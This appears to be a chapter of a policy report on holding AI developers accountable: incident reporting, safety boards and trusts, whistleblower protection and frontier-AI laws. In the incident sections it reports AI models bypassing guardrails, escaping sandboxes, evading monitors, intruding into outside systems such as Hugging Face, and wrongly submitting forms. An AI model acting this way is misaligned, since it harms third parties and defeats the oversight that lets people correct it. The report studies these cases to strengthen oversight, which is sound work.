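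Even a clear trigger doesn't guarantee an honest report. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but its first reports left out the dragging, the most informative detail about the software.

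California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The fines came later:

- $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, in June 2024
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, in September 2024
- $500,000 in a criminal case, in November 2024, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation

These add up to about $2.1 million, which is trivial for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits hurt much more, because Cruise couldn't run a driverless service in California without them. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. The crash itself and the company's finances contributed to this along with the false report. AI developers have no equivalent permit to lose in California, and a $1 million fine alone probably wouldn't deter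 a large one.

NHTSA could compare Cruise's account with video from the car. A regulator that gets a "short and plain statement" about an AI agent should likewise be able to demand the transcript, and the developer should have to preserve it.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 26 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating cases of problematic model behaviour (Mills, 2026). Unnamed sources put the number of cases in the "tens of thousands" and said it could grow.

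The count covered anything that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as a model bypassing its guardrails, escaping a sandbox (a sealed testing environment) or trying to avoid its monitors. It combined real-world events with internal tests, including some in which the company was deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. It also included both successful and failed attempts. Most of the incidents weren't known to have caused harm. Mills didn't break the total down by company, severity or setting.

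Mills also explained how a low rate can produce such a number. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and misbehavior in 2% of a million runs would amount to 20,000 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, but Anthropic had designed the task so that the model couldn't finish it any other way.

Earlier the same month, Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, after a search of about 481 million transcripts. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted successful intrusions into real systems, while Axios counted nearly everything. Even a single type of behaviour can give different totals. In its October report, Anthropic said it saw models wrongly submit forms in three settings, but there were at least 21 forms if the visa applications belong in this category. Anyone quoting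 an incident count should therefore say what they count as one incident.

The number shows that far more was happening than the companies had disclosed, and that outsiders had no way to tell the alarming cases from the routine ones. It doesn't establish Axios's conclusion that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known".

### Why more reports can be good news

A company can find more incidents because its models are behaving worse or because it is checking more closely. Suppose a developer runs a million tests in a year and its model misbehaves in 2% of them, or 20,000. If staff check one test in a hundred, they will find about 200 cases. The next year the developer runs the same number of tests, halves the rate to 1% and checks every test, so it finds 10,000. Its reported incidents have risen fiftyfold even though the model's behaviour has improved.

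In NHTSA's first batch of data, covering about ten months to May 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they sent crash data to the company automatically. Some other manufacturers heard about a crash only if a customer complained. NHTSA warned readers not to use the totals to compare companies' safety. NASA gives a similar warning about its aviation reports, because people choose whether to send them.

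A larger search doesn't always find more of the worst cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three intrusions. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. The much larger search that followed found the same four and nothing as bad or worse. This is fairly reassuring, but Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged. The result therefore depends partly on how well Claude can spot misbehaviour by models like itself.

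A company whose models were getting worse could also use this argument as an excuse and attribute the rise in reported incidents to better monitoring. To check that explanation, outsiders need to know how many runs took place, what share the company checked and whether it changed its method. The company could also rerun last year's search on this year's logs for a fair comparison.

They should also ask when each incident happened and when the company found it. Anthropic took 72 days to find the Philadelphia tip, at least four months to find the visa application from May and about seven months to find the January intrusion. If those gaps shrink to days, monitoring is getting better, even if the number of reports keeps rising.

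## Giving boards and outside panels power over safety decisions

An incident report, like an audit or an evaluator's warning, may go no further than the company's own board. That can be a good place for it, because directors can do something that evaluators can't, which is to stop a release. The White House accord relies on directors too, since it asks each company for a committee of independent ones. But plenty of boards and panels have had impressive members and very little power. Five questions help to show how much power one has:

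1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
2. What do they see without having to ask management?
3. Can they delay a release or stop an internal use?
4. Who hires and pays their staff?
5. What may they publish without the company's permission?

Look for the answers in charters, contracts and share filings. Announcements mostly list the members' achievements.

### How earlier boards and panels lost

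Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review powerful new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied that it had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had, and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand.

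OpenAI's directors didn't hear about it from management either. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist*, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about the breach, which nobody had mentioned in the meeting. Altman had also told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. A board with the right to approve releases has to know about them to use that right.

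On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired Altman, saying that he hadn't been "consistently candid" with them. On paper they were very powerful, because they controlled the nonprofit that controlled the business and no shareholder could vote them out. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. They were loyal to Altman, and they also had money at stake, because they were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Investors pressed for his return too, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

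An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, led to the firing (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), so this was not a case of a safety board losing to commercial interests. Still, the directors' main power was so drastic that using it nearly destroyed the company. A two-week delay to one model would have been much easier to defend to the staff.

Outside panels have usually had even less power. In March 2019 Google announced an ethics council of eight outsiders who would meet four times that year and would have no authority over any product. Thousands of employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything. A better choice of members might have saved the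 council, but Google could still have ignored its advice.

In 2019 Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, accepted its ethics board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. Three years later the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, following a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The resignations made the dispute public and may have helped stop the drones. But resigning is a protest members can make only once, and it removes the people most willing to object.

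### Meta's Oversight Board

The best argument for an outside panel is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on its social networks. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. The board publishes its reasons, and its trustees can't remove a member because of a ruling. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own, according to a founding member's article in Just Security. It recently overturned Meta's removal of an anti-scam video that the Taiwanese authorities had posted.

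Meta is the board's only funder, but the money goes through a trust, which received $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust prevents Meta from cutting the staff's pay right after a ruling it dislikes, though Meta can decline to refill it. The founding member says this dependence hasn't compromised the board but would still prefer an industry-wide fund. Such a fund would be a reasonable precaution, since members may think about the next payment even if no one mentions it.

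The board has been weaker at getting information. When it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, the company refused to answer seven of its 46 questions and answered two only in part. Facebook also told the board that a programme giving prominent users special treatment affected a small number of decisions. Leaked documents then showed that the programme covered millions of users, and the board concluded that the company hadn't been fully forthcoming.

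The board's remit is also narrow. It can order Meta to restore a post, but its recommendations on wider policy aren't binding. A committee tracks whether Meta follows them and publishes the results. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the board could only criticise the changes.

An AI company could copy the binding rulings, the published reasons and the trust, but it would probably find them harder to accept. Restoring a video costs Meta almost nothing, whereas halting a model could cost an AI company billions of dollars. An AI panel would also have to rule earlier, because a company can't recall a model whose weights it has published, the way Meta can restore a wrongly removed post. For this reason, the founding member wants AI panels to have a mandate to act before harm occurs.

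### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has become more independent since it started. When the board formed it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member, according to OpenAI (2024). He was therefore helping to supervise himself until he left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, became its chair.

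In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control and a stake of about 26%. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the restructuring, subject to conditions. OpenAI's signed memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) makes OpenAI's safety committee part of the nonprofit, so it doesn't answer to the business it oversees.

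The committee's greatest strength is that it can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes under the company's own thresholds. This is a good remedy when the company reads its Preparedness Framework generously, because that reading doesn't bind the committee. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. That right covers development as well as deployment, so it may extend to internal use.

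The committee has used its power at least a little. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested a delay twice without pushback and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of OpenAI's critics, reported this in a generally unfavourable review. The testimony partly answers a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) at the time of the restructuring, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why, and nobody knows what would happen if Altman refused a request.

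Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. If the committee has to step in to stop a release, it may miss one when it is busy or poorly informed, which can't happen if the company has to wait for the committee's signature. The contract should show which arrangement applies, but OpenAI hasn't published it.

The committee's information rights are limited by what management tells the company's board. Kolter may attend every meeting of that board and receives whatever information it regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about safety. But management didn't tell the board about the test in India. Not For Private Gain couldn't establish whether the committee had known of the warning signs before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

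The coalition also found no sign that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, even though the committee's members are part-time. This should be easy to fix because the memorandum obliges the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

But the nonprofit's board has mostly the same members as the company's. Altman sits on both, so he presumably has a vote on who supervises him. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who wasn't also on the company's, and the conditions required a second by late October.

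On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment seems to meet the condition. Christiano, who also advises the US government, is a leading researcher on AI alignment and should be hard to mislead about a model's behaviour. But he led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so the committee has gained knowledge partly by choosing someone with old ties to the company, which is the trade-off Thompson described.

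The committee does worst on publication. OpenAI hasn't published the 2024 document that defines the committee's authority, and the company, not the committee, issues the yearly public report that the memorandum requires. California's attorney general gets more information, through regular meetings and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and can take a dispute to court. That makes the attorney general a proper forum in Bovens's sense, though one that works mostly in private. Not For Private Gain also calls on OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's powers would survive a share offering, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

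### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They can't stop a release themselves, but they can elect some of the company's directors. A special share at first let them elect one director out of five, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They can now elect four out of seven.

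Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and the offering changed who elects the rest. The table's description of the earlier arrangement comes from a post by loops (2026), *Anthropic's corporate structure*, and its description of the later one comes mainly from Anthropic's filing for investors, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Seats | Who elected them before the offering | Who elects them now |
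|---|---|---|
| 4 | The trust | The trust, but its choice for one seat can go to an employee vote |
| 2 | Common shareholders | The founders |
| 1 | Investors with preferred shares | The founders |

The seven founders now jointly have one special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), this share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could become more powerful as founders leave.

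For now, the board seat that can go to an employee vote matters a great deal, because without it the trust freely controls three directors, the same number as the founders. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for that seat, or its attempt to remove that director without cause, and let employees decide, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

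Employees may well care more about safety than investors do, but they usually own shares too, and OpenAI's staff made the 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman impossible to sustain. Who sits on the nominating committee also matters. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't have to leave nominations to independent directors.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had already raised a similar worry, that stockholders might be able to overrule the trust. Anthropic's charter in early October gave them no way to do so, as loops found, but the trust's own agreement was still unpublished and might have given them one.

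The trust has also left some of its power unused. One of its four board seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and under the charter then in force, the chief executive could usually break a tie. Since the trust exists to choose a majority of the board, it shouldn't have gone five months without one.

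The trustees get advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also sent them its reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. These rights are useful, but the company writes the reports, and the trustees hadn't used their power to commission an outside review of the August 2026 report. The trust doesn't have to make public filings, so outsiders can't easily tell what staff it has or how often it has objected.

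If the trustees objected to a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Even the directors' role is uncertain. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a decision. OpenAI's committee is therefore much better placed to stop a particular model, while Anthropic's trust has more say over who runs the company, though a company could have both kinds of oversight.

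### Must directors put shareholders first?

One objection is that directors owe duties to shareholders, who may lose a lot of money if a model is late. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). He told the Associated Press that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk would be bad for public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so much higher than what their advisers thought the company was worth.

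A sale is unusual, though, because that is when American courts look hardest at whether directors got shareholders the best price. Courts rarely second-guess ordinary business decisions, and directors can easily argue that delaying a product that might cause a disaster is good for shareholders. Directors can even be sued for neglecting safety. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders proceed with a case against Boeing's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety around the time of two 737 MAX crashes. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The case settled for $237.5 million.

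The objection is stronger where the danger falls mostly on people outside the company and caution would cost shareholders a great deal. Public benefit status helps because it lets directors give weight to the public even when shareholders lose by it, but the directors still decide how much weight to give. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the status doesn't make directors accountable to the public, which is one reason the company created the trust. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors balance these interests, so someone who is harmed by a model but owns no shares can't. For a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough.

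OpenAI's conditions go further. On safety and security, the directors of the business may consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. This is the clearest rule any of these companies has, but OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count as safety and security. If the company treats a launch date as a commercial question, the rule may never apply to the choice of date.

The rule also can't remove every financial motive. The nonprofit's own stake is worth nearly $200 billion and pays for its charitable work, so a director could sincerely believe that a faster launch serves the mission. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

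### What a committee would need

A committee that reviews whether a company follows its safety rules could have the power to halt releases, as OpenAI's does, along with most of what the other bodies lacked. Its terms should be in the company's charter or in a contract that the company can't change alone.

- A body that the chief executive doesn't sit on appoints the members for fixed terms and can remove them only for misconduct. Members own no shares in the company and don't run its customers or suppliers. Nobody may leave a seat empty for more than 60 days.
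- The committee hires its own staff, perhaps six people at first, including engineers and a lawyer. The company pays a year's budget in advance into a protected account, as it would an auditor's fee.
- The staff can read test results, incident logs, permission records and the list of training runs without asking. Employees and outside evaluators can speak to them without a manager present.
- No release or major new internal use goes ahead without the committee's written approval, and silence doesn't count as approval. In an emergency managers can always switch a model off, but not on.
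- When a rule is unclear, the committee decides what it means before the company acts. OpenAI would then have had to ask about its "ambiguous" clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.
- Every quarter the committee picks a sample of decisions itself and checks them against the framework in force on the day. It also checks whether the company has fixed earlier problems.
- It publishes its own report twice a year, with the number of releases it delayed, the records it couldn't get and any dissent among its members. Its own lawyer decides what to redact. A member who resigns may say why.
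- If the company overrides or evades a decision, the committee tells the relevant regulator within two days.

This might cost several million dollars a year, and some releases would be late for no good reason. The committee could also become too friendly with the managers it sees every week, as bank examiners have done, so an outside auditor should review its work every year or two.

In Heron's case, the permission records would have been the most useful part. If the staff had read every new entry each Monday, they would have found the team lead's "minor" change by 15 February 2027. The committee could then have ordered the company to restore human review that afternoon, two months before Heron's release.

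## Protecting employees who report safety concerns

Even a safety committee with its own staff can read only the records it knows about. If Heron's developer produced 10,000 change tickets in early 2027 and an auditor read 500 at random, the auditor would have a 5% chance of picking the ticket for the 8 February change that switched off human review, but an engineer on that team could tell the auditor which ticket to read.

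Real overseers depend on employees for information too. OpenAI's directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Investigators in that position would get much further with help from an employee who knew which logs to demand.

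A law that protects employees who report safety concerns has to specify which concerns it covers, whom an employee may tell, whether the report stays confidential, what stops the employer from firing the employee for reporting, and what remedy the employee has if the employer does it anyway.

### Risks that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws for private companies protect people who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, such as securities fraud. But much of what worries AI researchers is legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned an official. It's unclear whether current law would have protected that employee. Federal workers are also protected when they warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. New York gives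 private employees similar protection, but most states don't.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply the broader test to AI companies. California's SB 53 uses similar words, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, with the same high threshold of casualties or damage as in the law's incident rules. Sayidali and colleagues reasonably object to this threshold, but they don't mention that SB 53 also protects an employee who reasonably believes that the developer has violated SB 53 itself, however small the danger. Because large developers must follow their published frameworks, breaking a promise in the framework can violate the law. If a company promises little in the framework the law requires, its employees therefore also have fewer violations to report.

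Section 113 of the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is ambiguous about whether it protects employees who report dangers that break no law. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an "AI violation" as a breach of federal law, which would exclude those dangers. But it also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under the statute for federal workers, which covers substantial and specific dangers. A court would have to decide whether that reference protects an engineer at a private company. Congress could remove the ambiguity by copying Grassley's wording.

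The EU protects employees who report breaches of its AI Act. This often covers reports that a company is ignoring a serious risk, because the Act requires the makers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce such risks.

### How the four sets of protections compare

| | California's SB 53 | EU channel for AI Act reports | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Section 113 of the draft act |
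|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Reporting tool open since November 2025; protection from retaliation since 2 August 2026 | Senate bill of May 2025; defence-bill amendment of June 2026 | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Employees; the amendment also covers contractors | Current and former employees and contractors |
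| Concerns | Danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers | Violations of federal law on AI; perhaps substantial and specific dangers |
| Whom they may tell | Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate | The employer, the EU's AI Office or national authorities; sometimes the public | Federal officials, Congress, or people inside the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a superior, or a colleague who can investigate |
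| Confidentiality | Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel | Reporters can stay anonymous, and officials must protect their identity | No special channel | No special channel |
| Remedies | Court orders and lawyers' fees | Each country sets them | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment to the annual defence bill gave Grassley's proposal its best chance of a vote. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that separate Senate talks on a wider AI safety bill had stalled by late September. The draft act's successor, the FRONTIER Act, was still in committee that month. Until one of these measures passes, AI employees outside California have to rely on older laws.

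### Whom to tell, and how privately

None of the three American texts protects an employee who tells a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. Officials are a sensible choice because they can receive a trade secret without spreading it. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. But METR may understand a technical worry much better than a state lawyer, and it may already have staff at the company. Lawmakers could also protect employees who report to evaluators already working under a confidentiality agreement with the company.

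The EU also protects people who go public, but mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

Anonymity offers limited protection when few people know about a problem. If only six people know that the company skipped a test, the company can narrow an anonymous report to those six. Anonymity can also prevent an investigator from asking questions, although the AI Office's tool lets officials exchange messages with an anonymous whistleblower. California requires companies to send monthly updates to anyone who uses their internal channel and a quarterly summary to officers and directors, so an urgent concern could take three months to reach the board.

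### Proving why someone lost their job

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove a dismissal like this was retaliation.

SB 53 and section 113 make retaliation easier to prove because the employee has to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

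Winning may still take a long time. Under section 113, the employee first complains to the Labor Department and can go to federal court if the department hasn't decided within 180 days. The award may also be too small. If an engineer with a $400,000 salary and $3 million in unvested shares were out of work for a year, double back pay would come to $800,000, and she would have to claim the shares separately as damages.

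American financial regulators go further and pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the large penalties their information leads to. Section 113 offers no reward. A share of the fine wouldn't help much in California, since 30% of a $1 million fine is $300,000.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later revealed the test in India, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's earned shares. It released most former employees from the agreements and dropped the clause from its standard exit papers.

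That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprinted. They wanted an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and no punishment for people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). In a letter from the Office of Senator Schatz, senators also asked the company whether it followed the non-retaliation rules it imposes on its suppliers.

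Even taking a concern to the board wasn't clearly safe. Earlier that year, OpenAI had dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In his account, which thezvi's *OpenAI #8* sets out, the company formally warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security, and later cited the memo as the reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI has said that his concerns didn't lead to his dismissal.

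SB 53 now bars developers from using a contract to stop covered employees from reporting to the people it lists. Section 113 would cancel any agreement to give up its protections. Neither prevents a company from paying a departing employee not to criticise it in the press.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives these details. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*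 (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the three were initially accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI has said little in public about firing the three researchers. It first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported OpenAI's response that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the firings to METR.

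The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). They heard different reasons. Korbak says the head of safety told him, but never put in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email, but that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and the IT department hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. The letter also denies that the three leaked concerns about the Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

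A more specific allegation emerged later in October, when OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. The link to METR comes from Korbak's account, while the reports about Signal concern someone at Redwood, so saying that OpenAI fired them for leaking to METR is too simple.

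The political response has been mild so far. On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked Sam Altman what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November and a promise not to fire people who share safety information. But they were in the minority and couldn't subpoena him. California's lawsuit relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law, so it is unlikely to settle whether the firings were legal. The researchers don't appear to have sued.

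If they sued under SB 53, their conversations with METR or Redwood wouldn't count as protected reports. They would have to show that a warning to someone the law lists as a recipient, such as a manager, contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove its reasons in court, although the disappearing messages may be gone.

### Guarding secrets without silencing staff

OpenAI has good reason to protect its model designs from competitors and foreign governments. The Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company can't let every employee decide which secrets to share with friends at other organisations, and disappearing messages make it hard to check afterwards what was shared. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and their use isn't evidence of what someone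 wrote.

The dismissals could silence other employees even if they were justified. Staff saw three safety colleagues lose their jobs and didn't learn exactly what they had done. An engineer who doesn't know what is allowed will probably hold back even permitted information, so METR will hear less. The timing made this worse, because on 9 September a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had already cited reports that OpenAI "may have limited an independent audit" of the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is a little overstated, since METR published a detailed report on the attack, but METR was involved only because OpenAI had invited it.

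The public evidence proves neither the leak nor the retaliation. OpenAI could have reduced the doubt without revealing secrets. It could have given staff a written list of what they may share with each evaluator. Before dismissing anyone who worked with evaluators, it could have had an outside lawyer check the evidence and report to the board's safety committee. It could then have told the remaining staff which rule the person broke.

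### One skipped evaluation, through each channel

Suppose an engineer on the evaluation team at Heron's developer, in California, discovers on 2 April 2027 that the company has skipped a biological-weapons evaluation that its published framework requires before release. The release is ten days away, and according to the draft system card, the company ran every required test.

She can raise the concern most quickly with her manager, and SB 53 protects her if she does. She doesn't need to show that Heron is dangerous, because a violation of the framework is enough. She should put the concern in writing so that she can later prove when she raised it.

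The company's anonymous channel is probably too slow, since her first update might not come until May. The board's safety committee may have the power to delay the release. SB 53 doesn't name directors among the people she may tell, but they probably count as people with authority over her.

Reporting to California's Attorney General is legally safer. The office could seek a fine for the skipped test and another if the company publishes the false statement, but it would struggle to stop the release in time. If she worked in sales, SB 53's protections wouldn't cover her, but she could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government.

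The EU's AI Office would be interested if the company planned to offer Heron in Europe. She could report anonymously, and officials could demand the test results. But European protection from retaliation may not help her much if she is fired in California.

Grassley's bill, if Congress passed it, would let her go to a federal agency or a member of Congress. But a skipped evaluation doesn't clearly meet the bill's danger test, because she doesn't know whether Heron could help someone make a pathogen. She knows only that nobody checked, so she would have to argue that releasing Heron unchecked is itself a substantial and specific danger. Under section 113, she would need either a violation of federal law or a judge who accepted the broader reading.

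An evaluator working inside the company might understand the problem in minutes, but none of the American texts would protect the employee's conversation with it. If the evaluator had terms like Apollo's at OpenAI, it would also have to involve the company before discussing anything substantive with her. If she went to a journalist instead, the story could be published before the release, but she would risk her job and her unvested shares.

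The employee should write to her manager and the safety committee on 2 April and call a lawyer the same day. If nobody has scheduled the test by 6 April, she should go to the Attorney General. She should describe the skipped test and say where the records are, but she should not take the model's files or any dangerous biological details.

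## Writing the duties into law and supervising the auditors

The employee who found the skipped evaluation can take her complaint to California's Attorney General because SB 53 made her company's published framework enforceable. Turning a promise into a duty usually takes four things: a minimum standard that the company can't rewrite, an outsider who checks compliance, a regulator with enough information to notice a breach, and a penalty large enough to affect the company's decisions. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, who similarly said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including measurement standards and compulsory repairs.

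### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws. They apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The EU's AI Act covers more companies and gives its regulator more power. The state dates below come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

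| Law | In force | Standard | Outside check | What the regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The company's own framework | None required | Summaries of internal-use assessments, incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The company's own framework | None required | The same, plus a register of large developers |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | The company's own framework | Yearly independent audit | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report |
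| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | A legal duty to assess and reduce systemic risks | Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice, with exceptions | Documents on request and access to test the model |

The state laws are weakest on the standard because they still let each company write its own, although that standard is now more visible. They list the topics that a framework must cover, such as how the company sets its danger thresholds, but set no limit on how much danger is acceptable. A company could choose a threshold that its models will never reach and still comply. It can also change the framework later, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

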